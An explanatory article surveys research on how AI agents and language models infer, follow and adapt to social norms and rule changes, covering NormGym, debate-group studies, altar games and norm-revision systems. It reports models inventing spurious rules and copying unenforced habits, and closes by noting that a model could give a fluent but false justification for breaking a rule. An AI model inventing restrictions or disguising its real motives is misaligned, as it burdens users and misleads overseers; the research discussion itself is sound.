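The stronger models' guesses improved quickly for about 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, well short of the right answer. They didn't stop for lack of evidence, since the models went on breaking the rule and receiving sanctions for it. (GPT-5.6 Sol graded the guesses, including its own. When the researchers showed people 300 of these grades, the people agreed with about 70 per cent of them.)

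A model's guess about the rule improved most after the model itself broke the rule, less after someone else broke it, and hardly at all when others complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from a different social group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other customers make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it kept the same guess. It changed its guess only when it received a penalty itself.

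This failure is striking because a single one of those moves should have been enough to show that the act was permitted. Every violation in this café draws a red X, so an act that goes unmarked even once is permitted. Unlike the observer in the berry example, the model didn't have to consider that a violation might go unpunished by chance. It kept only the ten most recent steps in full, so it never saw all 173 moves together, but that hardly excuses the failure, since it could have corrected its guess at every step.

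The experiment's design may partly explain the preference for first-hand evidence. According to the paper's appendix, the text given to the model at each step includes any sanction on the newcomer, as do the model's records of earlier steps, while sanctions on others appear only as marks in the picture. A model that reads text more reliably than pictures would learn more from its own mistakes, even if it were good at social inference. Describing everyone's sanctions in words would test this. Most human participants reported relying on what they saw others do, or equally on that and their own violations.

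Models also invented rules. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules in its final guess, although only one existed. The grader classed 43 per cent of its rules as spurious and another 29 per cent as repetitions of the task instructions. In one café, it correctly described a queue that had to bend to the left, then added a required exit route and several off-limits areas. A model can obey an invented ban without failing a test, because doing so breaks no real rule. For the same reason, a model that kept obeying a repealed ban could pass every test.

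Training helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it passed no tests. The best version, which had practised both choosing permitted moves and judging whether other agents' moves broke the rule, passed 7 of the 51 tests in the café (13.7 per cent). Yet its accuracy on the judging task was 83.6 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent for the untrained model. It could use evidence about other agents when a question called for it, but its guesses still barely changed when it saw those agents comply or receive sanctions in the café. A larger model might respond better to the same training, but the researchers didn't try one.

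### A debate group that stops answering

In a study by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer running on a small model, Gemma-3 4B, discusses difficult multiple-choice questions with two established members running on GPT-5 nano. Discussion raises the newcomer's accuracy, so it has a reason to take part. But the members share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed an arbitrary style rule, such as including a smiley in every message or using the invented word "plok" instead of "therefore". Otherwise, they reply "No response."

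This sanction is realistic, since people often punish a breach of manners by going quiet. It is far less informative than a red X, because the newcomer can tell that something was wrong with its message but not what. The newcomer also has examples to learn from, since it spends the early questions mostly watching the members talk to each other. It takes part more and more over the course of 50 questions.

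Remembering the last ten debates wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the rule. Its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent, and even a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, seldom followed the rules when it had only this kind of memory. Wynn and colleagues therefore added what they call a normative module, which rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out and can call on a more powerful model to do so. They compared four designs:

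- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble the members' messages, without ever stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the rule from the members' conversations, then edits the message to satisfy it.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with those of the newcomer's that met with silence.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each member seems to believe about the rule and how it enforces it.

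All four designs raised rule-following, and the one that never states a rule did best, with an average of 61.4 per cent. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model, which followed the rules 63.3 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B and 5.9 per cent with Qwen3 8B. If the first stage gets the description wrong, the second stage still applies it.

Some of the 48 rules were much easier to follow than others. Modules followed rules that needed one small insertion, such as a symbol, about 61 per cent of the time, but those requiring an exact count only 17 per cent of the time. Other differences had little to do with how complicated the rule was. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a rule to begin every message with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but only 1.6 per cent of the time when the word was "zorbax". Wynn and colleagues suggest that how a model splits words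 into pieces, the templates it learned in training and chance variation between runs can matter as much as the rule itself. If so, when a group replaces one such rule with another of the same form, its language models might follow the new rule far better or far worse than the old one, even if they have noticed the change.

### Habits that nobody enforces

A newcomer also has to work out which behaviors are rules. Wynn and colleagues tested this by giving individual members habits of their own, such as adding a star or using a particular word. Newcomers copied these habits even though the other members didn't care about them and ignoring them had no downside. Modules that followed the real rule better also tended to copy the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. Modules that looked at sanctions copied the habits somewhat less.

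Their written descriptions show the same confusion. In one community, the only rule was to include a lightning-bolt symbol. The Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must contain the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

Psychologists call this over-imitation, which means copying actions that serve no purpose in the task. Children do it too, often because they think an adult's odd action is a rule. Copying everything is reasonable for a newcomer who can't tell what caused the silence, because it is a safe way to include whatever the group demands. But children copy less when a pointless action leaves them worse off, and Wynn and colleagues checked whether language models do the same.

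Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the members lengthy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The newcomer and its modules knew about the limit, so a sensible newcomer would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Instead, accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly all the modules, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. From these falls, they conclude that the models kept copying the habits even though this hurt their performance. But the falls could have another cause. A rule is harder to spot in a transcript full of sonnets and checklists, so a module might follow it less often even if it copied none of them. Counting the copied sonnets would settle the question.

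*NormGym* also includes a check for confusion between habits and rules, and its result looks much better. The researchers gave every other customer a habit that nobody enforced, such as using the same exit or pausing after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol still passed every test on six of eight rules, and the main text reports that it never mistook the habit for the rule. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, though:

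| | *NormGym* | Wynn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma-3 4B, with modules that use other models |
| Sanction | Red X on the violator, at once | "No response." |
| Who has the habit | All the other agents | Individual members |
| Rules | Eight that the model had already solved perfectly | Drawn from the general list |
| Main measure | Whether the model still passes | How often the newcomer copies |

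The choice of rules matters most, because the researchers used only rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved perfectly. They therefore tested whether a habit could disturb a secure inference, but not how often the model would confuse habits with rules when it was unsure, which is when confusion is most likely. Even among these eight rules, the model did worse on both that banned a door. In one case, according to the appendix, it took the other customers' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way. The model could also copy the habit and still pass, because pausing after every move only makes a customer take longer to finish. Claude Opus 5's long lists of spurious rules suggest that strong models can be confused about what is a rule even without a planted habit.

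The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. A stronger model and a clearer sanction may both reduce the confusion, but nobody has run the same model in both settings, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Within the debate experiments, better rule-following went with more copying, which is a reason to doubt that greater capability alone will stop the copying.

### If the rule changed halfway

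Neither study shows what a model would do if the community revised its rule at step 100, but several findings suggest it would have trouble adapting. The points that follow are inferences from those findings.

A new ban should be easier for the model to learn than a repeal. The model would break the ban, receive a sanction and reconsider, and sanctions were the only evidence that reliably improved its guesses. A repeal produces no sanctions, so the model would have to notice other agents doing the formerly forbidden thing without a penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to notice something similar 173 times. A penalty eventually made it doubt a ban that didn't exist, but a model that believed in a repealed ban might never receive a penalty. Like the simple reward learner, it would probably learn a ban quickly but drop it slowly, even with evidence of the repeal in its context.

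The early plateau is another bad sign, since the model's guess would have largely stopped improving by the time of a late rule change. This isn't conclusive, because a sanction for something that had been safe for 100 steps would be more unexpected than another sanction under the old rule, and might lead the model to revise its guess.

The way these agents store their experience could also slow their adaptation. In *NormGym*, the memory keeps up to five older steps that ended in a sanction, however long ago they happened. After a repeal, those records would keep supporting the old rule until newer sanctions replaced them. The debate modules drop everything older than ten debates, so their records would eventually cover only the new rule. Until then, the records would cover both rules, and a module that doesn't distinguish the rule from everyone's habits would probably require messages to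 follow both. A message can do that if the group has switched from a star to a lightning bolt, but not if messages used to begin with "gramblix" and must now begin with "zorbax".

Over-imitation would make a gradual change harder to follow. When a group drops a rule, some members will keep following it from habit, and a newcomer that can't tell habits from rules will copy them. If many members are language models that over-imitate, each may take the others' habit as evidence that the rule still holds, and the group could keep following a rule that nobody enforces any more.

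### Groups that change their own norms

Before either of these studies, Li, Sun and colleagues proposed an "EvolutionaryAgent" in *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (2024), an early attempt to have cooperative norms evolve over time. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how selection can produce new norms. Agents that conform more closely are more likely to reproduce, so their strategies spread and gradually settle into a norm. A population can adapt this way even if none of its members revises a belief, but the process does little to help a single agent adjust to a new rule.

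In later experiments, the agents choose their own norms. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulate groups that live off a shared stock of fish. The agents choose how hard to fish, and they can punish one another at some loss to themselves. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a norm in a short text, and they all vote. The program sends the winning text to every agent to guide its fishing and punishment in the next round. The norm can change every round, but the agents never have to infer the change.

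Models differed in how readily they used this power. When fish were plentiful, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents quickly adjusted the fishing level in their norm, cautiously raised it after round 40, and often lasted all 50 rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents left the level almost unchanged and typically collapsed after about 30 rounds. Voting seemed to help in general. Groups that could vote but couldn't see how well others were doing lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with 16 for groups that could do neither. These figures measure how long groups survived, not how soon an agent's fishing reflected a newly adopted norm or whether the agent kept to the old one for a while.

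In the same study, Gupta and colleagues also tested a lapse in enforcement, though with simple programmed agents instead of language models. They switched off punishment at round 15 while the group's limit on each agent's catch stayed in place. Cooperation soon declined and the fish ran out faster. A newcomer who looked only at the catches might have thought the limit had been repealed.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) comes closer to testing how agents change a norm they have already learned. The researchers let a population settle on a shared name for something, then introduced agents that always used a different name. When there were enough of these committed agents, the whole population switched to their name. With fewer, the population ended up mixed, with the committed agents still using their own name.

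The share of committed agents needed to change a convention was 2 per cent of the population in one case with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 67 per cent in another with Llama-2-70b-Chat. Populations gave up a name less readily if they would have tended to choose it anyway. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could abandon the name they were less inclined to choose with no committed agents at all. So a language-model group can drop an established convention because of a leaning that its members share from training, without anyone in the group proposing a change. A naming convention isn't quite a social rule, however. The committed agents changed it by repetition, and the experiment didn't test whether any agent regarded the old name as compulsory or the new one as a breach.

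In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) ask agents what they think others ought to do. Twelve agents play in groups of four, and each decides how many of its ten tokens to put into a common fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and splits it equally among the group, so each token an agent contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that agent and 1.6 to the group as a whole. After every round, each agent privately reports the contribution it considers typical and the one it considers socially acceptable.

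When the agents could talk before contributing, they soon rarely proposed alternatives. In the first seven rounds, 23 per cent of messages proposed a different contribution from the one first suggested. In the last six rounds, fewer than 5 per cent did, and about 95 per cent recommended keeping contributions as they were. Such agreement makes a norm stable but leaves few occasions to revise it.

The researchers then replaced four of the twelve agents with others whose standard for an acceptable contribution was half the group's, leaving the game's rules unchanged. This immediately disrupted both contributions and reported standards, but the newcomers and the other agents then converged again. The gap almost closed within five rounds when the replacement came at round 20, but part of it remained when the replacement came at round 10, which suggests that a longer-established norm is harder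 to dislodge. Although the newcomers made up a third of the population, they didn't impose their standard, and unlike the committed agents in the naming experiment, they could be persuaded to change it.

Muralidharan and colleagues found that agents' reported standards recovered faster than their contributions. The reports therefore provide information that contributions alone don't. They could help an observer tell whether a rule has been broken or revised, much as asking park visitors whether littering is still wrong could. But asking for the reports also affected the behavior being studied, raising contributions in all four models tested. The agents saw their own earlier answers when they next decided how much to give.

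## Can agents learn to follow an announced source of rules?

In many groups, someone announces the rules, such as a court that publishes its judgments or an elder who settles disputes in front of the village, so nobody has to infer them from conduct. A learning agent could use such a source to keep up with changes. An agent that has learned to sanction whatever the source forbids can adopt a new rule by reading it, without being punished first, while one that has only learned to sanction anyone who plants green berries has to start learning again when the rule changes. Two projects from 2024 gave agents a source of this kind. The source never changed its announcement in either project's published experiments, but a later version of one project does change the rule.

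### What an announcement adds

An agent can't respond to an announcement it doesn't observe. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) uses descriptions of institutions to train robots in normative behaviour, but notes that its agents can't take a change of norms into account because they don't observe the institution. Adding the institution to their observations would make this possible, but it would also make learning harder by giving them more to learn from at once.

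In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that a recognised source of rules lets a group change its rules without losing order. When the law starts to require seat belts, for example, people adjust and life goes on. They also propose a measure of normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the acts that caused them and adjust. An agent is competent to within $\epsilon$ if, across a range of communities, it does at most $\epsilon$ worse than an agent that already knows each community's rules and sanctions. If agents can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished, $\epsilon$ can't fall below a certain level. Letting agents read the rules from a recognised source offers a way around that limit.

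An announcement can also help an agent distinguish between explanations that fit the observed conduct equally well. After two unpunished meals, the observer in the earlier berry example gave a 49 per cent chance that the ban had been repealed, 49 per cent that enforcement had lapsed and 2 per cent that people still enforced the ban. Suppose it now checks a notice board that shows the current rule correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the board still lists the ban, the chance of a repeal drops to about 5 per cent and the chance of a lapse rises to about 91 per cent. If the board lists the berry as permitted, the chance of a repeal rises to about 95 per cent.

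The board is useful because it is right 95 per cent of the time. If it were right only half the time, the observer would learn nothing from reading it. The observer therefore has to learn which sources to follow, and keep watching how people punish, because a group may stop following a source it used to respect.

### An altar in the berry field

*Altared Environments*, a workshop paper by Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, gives reinforcement learners a visible source of rules. Sixteen agents play a version of Vinitsky and colleagues' planting game, again with berries of three colours. An agent earns one point for a berry, or two if it is the agent's favourite colour. As before, the group gains by settling on one colour even though its members' favourites differ, and each agent has an incentive to leave planting to the others because planting earns nothing.

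The altar is a three-by-three patch of squares in the middle of the map. It shows the approved colour, which was always red. An agent has to step onto the altar to read it. The agent's memory slot starts empty and, after the visit, holds a picture of the altar, which becomes part of what the agent observes.

As in the earlier game, an agent's colour shows what it last planted, though the agent may turn grey after eating. Agents can zap each other, and each zap takes 10 points from the target. Any target that isn't red counts as a violator, even if it planted red berries earlier and has since turned grey. Agents therefore have to keep planting red berries to comply with the rule.

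The researchers compared three conditions, which differed in what a zap was worth to the shooter and in whether agents could see the rule:

| Condition | Altar | Zapping a red agent | Zapping any other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | None | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | None | −10 | +10 |
| Altar | Red | −10 | +10 |

The hidden-rule condition follows the design of Köster and colleagues, in which the game rewards correct punishment but never shows agents the rule.

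Agents with the altar earned the most and stayed ahead of the hidden-rule agents throughout training. (Earnings here include the points that targets lost but not what shooters gained or lost.) In both the altar and hidden-rule conditions, more than 95 per cent of the field was a single colour by the middle of an episode, while the free-sanctioning agents never settled on one. The altar agents were better at sharing the work. After 400 rounds of training, most of them had stopped free-riding and planting other colours, but several hidden-rule agents had not.

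Incorrect zaps became rarer in both conditions. Correct zaps kept increasing among the altar agents, but the hidden-rule agents mostly stopped zapping. This difference matters because agents are tempted to stop planting once the field is red, and the group needs some agents to punish those who stop.

The rewards may help explain why the hidden-rule agents gave up. Zapping gains an agent reward on average if more than half of its targets are violators. If agents start by planting the three colours equally often, at least two-thirds of them are violators, so a beginner gains by firing at anyone. It needs to tell red agents from the rest only after red has become common. Agents that had learned to fire indiscriminately might have stopped when it no longer gained them reward, though the researchers didn't test this.

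### An unchanging altar

These results don't show that any agent learned to read the altar. Let $x$ be the colour of a possible target and $c$ the colour on the altar. An agent that reads the altar zaps when $x \neq c$, while one that has memorised the rule zaps when $x \neq \text{red}$. As long as $c$ is red, the two agents zap the same targets and earn the same rewards, so training can't favour one over the other.

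This also makes the altar's advantage puzzling. The researchers suggest that seeing the altar helped agents connect the rule with the rewards for enforcing it, but a colour that never changes can't help an agent predict which zaps will be rewarded. The only thing that varied was whether an agent's memory slot was full or empty, and the rewards didn't depend on that.

Something else must have produced the difference. An agent could infer from a full slot that the episode has been running for a while, which might be useful because these agents had no other memory. Chance differences between training runs could also explain it, and the paper doesn't report how many runs there were. A control altar showing a meaningless symbol would help settle the matter. If agents did just as well with the symbol, they weren't benefiting from the announcement.

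*Altared Environments* leaves altars with changing content, conflicting altars and unreliable altars to future work. The researchers expected agents that had learned to recognise an altar to adapt quickly in a new environment, but they didn't test this.

### An altar that changes colour

By the end of that year, the researchers had a version in which the rule changes. *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024), a conference tutorial, describes it as work under review. Seven agents collect apples from six patches, which form a red, a blue and a green zone. Apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents can permanently destroy a patch by picking too many.

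The rule allows harvesting in only one zone at a time. The game picks that zone at random, favouring those with more apples, and picks again when the zone's apples fall below a threshold. The altar changes colour to match. If every zone is badly depleted, the altar shows a yellow fire and the rule forbids all harvesting. Zapping a violator earns a net 10 points and removes it from the game for 25 steps, while zapping anyone else loses 10.

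In this experiment, the rule, the altar's announcement and the rewards for enforcement all change together. In the comparison group, the rule and the rewards change in the same way but agents see no altar, so the experiment compares announced revisions with unannounced ones. According to the tutorial, agents with the altar earned significantly more, depleted significantly fewer apples, and imposed more correct sanctions and fewer incorrect ones. The tutorial doesn't give the size of these differences.

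The agents also learned to visit the altar regularly. Each visit takes time that an agent could spend picking apples, so the visits suggest that the altar's information was worth having. An agent that hasn't visited since the last rule change may keep punishing others for harvesting in a zone where it has just become legal.

This is much better evidence that agents read the messages than the red altar could provide. But this altar had only four messages, and agents saw them repeatedly during training. They could have learned a separate habit for each one without learning anything that would help with a fifth. Some of the reduction in depletion may also have come from removals rather than better compliance, because agents removed from the game can't pick apples.

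The tutorial asks whether agents can learn to "punish what's on the altar" rather than to punish agents who eat a particular colour of berry. It proposes training agents with an altar in a game about poisonous berries and then moving them to the apple game, but reports no results from this transfer.

### Which chieftain does the village follow?

In both altar games, the program rewards agents for punishing in line with the altar, so an agent would gain from following it even if nobody else did. Outside such games, sources have no such built-in reward. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, says that a source is authoritative only because members expect one another to consult it when they decide whom to punish. A newcomer has to find out which source that is.

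*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) sets this problem for a language-model agent running on GPT-4. The agent joins a farming village called Skymeadow and is told to be a good citizen. Each villager can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums, and the agent is told that the village does better if everybody harvests the same crop. At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick. The other villagers follow fixed policies and sanction people by criticising them.

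The researchers gave some agents a normative module, which works differently from the module of the same name that Wynn and colleagues later tested. Before the agent acts, the module predicts whether the community would criticise the act and whether each chieftain would. It keeps a weight for each chieftain and adjusts it according to how well that chieftain's predicted criticism matches the community's.

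Suppose the village follows one of three chieftains, each chieftain starts with a weight of 1, and the module halves a chieftain's weight after every mismatch. After three mismatches each, the two rivals have weights of 1/8. The authoritative chieftain, still at 1, then has 80 per cent of the total weight.

In the first experiment, a single chieftain called for apples, but the villagers picked another fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed her. The agent with the module often picked apples anyway when only one other villager was present, but almost never did when there were five. The agent without the module kept picking a large proportion of apples despite the criticism.

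The second experiment had several chieftains, and the villagers followed the one who called for apples. The agent with the module picked apples at least 90 per cent of the time in every version. The agent without it often failed to settle on apples, especially when few villagers were present to criticise it. Sarkar and colleagues ran each version only three times and measured behaviour after it had settled, which usually happened within four to eight steps.

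An agent that ignored the chieftains and copied its neighbours would have passed both experiments, because the right answer was always to pick what the neighbours picked, whether or not they followed a chieftain. The results therefore show that the module made the agent pay more attention to the community, but they can't show that the agent learned to trust a source.

The villagers' conversation was a poor guide to the rule. In one printed run, they repeatedly urged each other to respect the elders' wisdom and diversify the harvest, while nearly all of them picked bananas every time. A newcomer that believed them would have concluded that the rule was to mix the crops.

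Weighting the sources would help if the rule changed. If a trusted chieftain switched from apples to plums, the weights would stay the same, and the module could predict at once that picking apples would now draw criticism. A change of chieftain would be harder to handle. If the village in the illustration follows one chieftain for ten steps and then switches to a rival who had been wrong every time, the rival's weight will have fallen to $1/2^{10}$, and the old chieftain's weight won't drop below it until the eleventh mismatch. The longer the old chieftain has ruled, the longer the module will take to adjust to the new one. The researchers could avoid this by setting a minimum weight.

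Hadfield described the module as fairly simple, since it prompts the model to notice what people punish. She considers it an open question whether language models need a special module like this. Her 2026 essay with Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell still lists finding and consulting sources of rules among the capabilities developers need to build.

### Changing the announcement

The berry game would need only a few changes to test whether an agent reads a source or has memorised a rule. In training, the altar would show red in some episodes and green in others, and the rewards for sanctioning would match the colour shown. A second altar, with a different shape, would switch between red and green at random, with no effect on the rewards. After training, the experimenters would freeze the agents' parameters, so that any change in behaviour had to come from what the agents saw.

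In one trial, the authoritative altar would turn blue, a colour neither altar had shown before. In another, the authoritative altar would keep its colour and the second altar would turn blue. An agent enforces blue if it zaps red and green agents and spares blue ones.

| Authoritative altar turns blue | Second altar turns blue | What the agent has probably learned |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces blue | Ignores the change | To read the authoritative source |
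| Enforces blue | Enforces blue | To follow any altar |
| Doesn't enforce blue | Ignores the change | One or more memorised rules |
| Doesn't enforce blue | Enforces blue | To follow the wrong source |

The third row needs a further check, in which the authoritative altar switches from red to green. An agent that handles green but not blue has memorised a response to each familiar colour. One that also fails with green may have learned only one rule, or may not have gone back to look at the altar. The experimenters could rule out the second possibility by placing the agent on the altar first.

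It would also help to test agents one at a time, as Köster and colleagues did when they put copies of their agents in an empty room. In a group, an agent might switch to blue only because its neighbours had.

The experimenters should measure planting separately from zapping, because an agent may have learned whom to zap from the rewards that matched the altar, and what to plant from being zapped. If it enforces blue while still planting red, it has learned what the altar means for its own rewards but not that its neighbours will punish by the same standard. The opposite result would be worse for the group, because an agent that plants blue but still zaps blue planters is punishing others for obeying the new rule.

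The orchard needs a similar test. The authoritative chieftain would switch from apples to plums, and the newcomer would have to choose before seeing anyone else harvest. An agent that copies its neighbours would pick apples again, while one that trusts the chieftain would pick plums. In a separate run, the authoritative chieftain would stay with apples while a rival called for plums.

Language models would probably find the first run easier than the second. In the first, the newcomer only has to do what the trusted chieftain announces, whereas the newcomer in *NormGym* has to infer a hidden rule from conduct and sanctions. In the second, it has to disregard an instruction because of who gave it. Without the module, the GPT-4 agent in the orchard kept obeying a chieftain whom everyone else ignored. Newer models may be better at judging whom to obey, but a model that follows whatever it is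 told would adapt quickly to any announced revision, real or false.

In a last variation, the authoritative chieftain would call for plums while the villagers kept picking apples and criticised anyone who didn't. The newcomer should try plums at first and return to apples as the criticism mounts. The number of steps this takes would matter as much as the final choice. An agent that stops following the chieftain after seeing one villager pick an apple has mistaken a single violation for a loss of authority, while one that never stops will keep obeying an announcement the village has rejected.

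## Who may change a rule, and must an agent accept the change?

An announcement changes a rule only if the announcer has the power to change it. The rule changes when the chieftain whom a village follows switches from apples to plums, but not when a passing trader calls for plums. A group's rules of change determine who may alter its rules of conduct and how, for instance by a majority vote in a council. Hart called rules of conduct, which cover what people must and mustn't do, primary rules, and counted rules of change among the secondary rules.

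Hart pointed out that using a legal power incorrectly is different from breaking a duty. Unlike a thief, somebody who signs a will without enough witnesses has done nothing wrong, but the will has no legal effect.

An agent that knows its group's rules of change can check whether a new rule is valid without watching anyone obey or break it. It checks whether the announcer had the power to make the rule and took the required steps. If both are true, the rule has changed, even if everyone still follows the old one out of habit. Otherwise, the old rule stands.

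Designers who write a system's rules explicitly can also program the procedure for changing them. One existing program revises rules based on records of behaviour, and another revises them when agents request it. In both, agents receive notice of the change, so they don't have to learn it from sanctions.

### Revising a rule from driving records

A road authority that wants to avoid collisions has to forbid something each driver controls, such as high speed, because collisions also depend on other drivers and the weather. Such a rule may not help. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that checks whether the rule is helping and revises it if not.

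The program works on prohibitions with three parts: a condition that brings the prohibition into force, what it forbids, and a deadline at which it ends. In one example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

The data are records of individual journeys, which list the type of vehicle and its speed at each point on the road. A separate evaluator, either a person or another program, labels each journey good or bad according to the authority's aims. The rule sorts the same journeys into those that obeyed it and those that broke it, and the program compares the two classifications:

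| | Obeyed the rule | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Good journey | Correctly allowed | Wrongly forbidden |
| Bad journey | Wrongly allowed | Correctly forbidden |

A rule's accuracy is the share of journeys that it correctly allows or correctly forbids.

If the rule forbids too many good journeys, the program can loosen it in three ways. It can narrow the condition, so that the limit covers only cars that enter the second kilometre at over 100 km/h. It can forbid less, by raising the limit to 90. Or it can end the limit sooner, at the fifth kilometre. To tighten the rule, it does the reverse, for example by extending the limit to trucks. It can also combine loosening and tightening, so that the new rule forbids some journeys the old one allowed and allows some the old one forbade. The program generates a set of candidate rules and picks the most accurate, keeping the old rule if none is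 more accurate.

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues' *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter account of the work, reports a test on a simulated highway. The researchers ran 100 simulations, each with a different random rule and 1,500 cars and trucks. Three-quarters of the vehicles always obeyed the rule, and the rest ignored it and tried to go as fast as they could. A journey was good if the vehicle's emissions stayed below 100 grams per second and it covered the ten kilometres in under 450 seconds, an average of more than 80 km/h.

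| Permitted revision | Mean accuracy afterwards | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | | |
| Loosening | 0.56 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Tightening | 0.75 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Any mixture | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

Loosening did little because, according to Dell'Anna and colleagues, most of the original rules were already too weak. Tightening was less dependable than the averages suggest. It didn't improve at least half of the rules, and large improvements to some of the others raised the mean. Accuracy also couldn't fall on these journeys, because the program could keep the old rule. Journeys that the program hadn't used for the revision are a fairer test. Across the wider set of experiments, the average improvement was about 13 per cent on those journeys, compared with about 30 per cent on the journeys it had used.

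These scores measure how well a new rule sorts journeys that vehicles made under the old one. Drivers who obeyed the new rule would drive differently, and their journeys might be better or worse than one would expect from the records.

The method also uses violations as evidence. A journey that breaks the rule and turns out well counts in favour of loosening it, whatever the driver's reasons. It is still a violation at the time, and the driver can be fined for it. Drivers have no say in the revision. The program treats the evaluator's labels as correct, so whoever controls the labels decides which way the rules change.

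### Letting agents ask for a change

In *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023) object that programs of this kind serve the system's goals even when that stops individual agents from reaching their own. Their alternative draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's principles for lasting institutions, which include letting the people under a rule help change it.

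An agent that runs into a problem reports what it tried to do, what happened, what it expected and why. The report goes to a synthesiser, a program responsible for a particular set of agents. The synthesiser searches for a rule change that would make the agent's action acceptable without conflicting with the other rules. It then sends the proposed change to the other synthesisers, each of which checks whether its own agents could still carry out the action under the new rules. If a majority agree, the proposal goes to a final authority, the Oracle, which has a list of revisions it won't accept.

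These steps work as a rule of change in Hart's sense, because a proposal must pass all of them to change the rules. The designers also mark by hand which rules the synthesisers may alter. The synthesisers cannot change the others, just as a parliament cannot amend certain clauses of some constitutions.

The researchers tried this with eight agents that had to explore two rooms. They planted a different fault in the rules in each version and ran each version eight times.

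| Fault | Correct revision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room commits an "early bird" violation | Delete the rule | 6 |
| No rule records that an arriving agent is in the room | Add the rule | 5 |
| The limit on occupants applies even during a meeting | Add an exception for meetings | 8 |
| The early bird rule, plus an impossible condition in another rule | Delete the rule and the condition | 8 |

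In the meeting example, one room held two agents and the other held one. An agent that entered a full room learned that this exceeded the limit, so it left, sent a request and waited. Some synthesisers proposed abolishing the limit, but the Oracle refused. In every run, at least one synthesiser eventually proposed an exception for meetings. Until the Oracle approved it, entering a full room was a violation, even for an agent whose request would later succeed. Afterwards, entering a full room was a violation only outside meetings.

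The failures came from missing information, because a synthesiser observes only what happens to its own agents and may not detect what an action led to. Three runs with the missing rule got stuck, and the researchers had to stop them by hand.

This procedure establishes who changed a rule and when, but it only weakly checks whether the change is good. The other synthesisers check only whether their agents can perform the action, and with two synthesisers, a majority of the others is a single vote. The agents also never broke a rule on purpose, and Morris-Martin and colleagues describe them as naively blaming the rules for anything that went wrong. An agent that wanted to remove a useful rule could file the same kind of request, and the Oracle's list would be the main defence against it.

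### Breaking a rule in order to change it

Some agents ask for a change by breaking the rule in public. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an institution should respond to this differently from ordinary cheating. They use "disobedience" for an intentional violation and distinguish four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
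| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction it and check whether monitoring is good enough |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical help | Record the violation but waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images of breasts to promote cancer checks and breastfeeding | Sanction it and log it as a reason for reform |
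| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich | Sanction it and keep it out of the reform process |

The design has three stages. A monitor determines which rules applied and whether the agent broke one. A classifier then identifies the kind of violation, and a dispatcher sends the case to the matching response. Accidental violations get a milder response and serve as feedback to the institution that it should explain its rules better.

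Slavkovik and colleagues keep the rules separate from the policy for enforcing them. When the institution excuses the taxi with the sick passenger, the record shows a violation with a waived sanction, and the speed limit does not change. In the berry example, such a record would show an observer that somebody had granted an exception, so the observer wouldn't conclude from the unpunished meal that the rule had been repealed.

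The paper also describes how an agent might choose to protest. The agent compares its options in pairs, adding up the weights of the reasons for each option and against the alternative. In the example of the banned images, the reasons against staying silent add up to 5 and the reasons for it to 4, so the agent concludes that it must protest. The researchers chose these weights themselves, and a small change can alter the result. If losing its account mattered one point more to the agent, the totals would be equal, and it could either protest or obey.

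### Can an institution judge motives?

The classifier relies mostly on what an agent declares, because it has no access to the agent's motive. To count as civil disobedience, a violation must come with an open announcement, a relevant explanation, a call to change the rule and a willingness to accept punishment. The institution checks that the explanation fits the facts, but not that it was the agent's real reason. A language model could therefore write a fluent protest about an act it chose for another reason.

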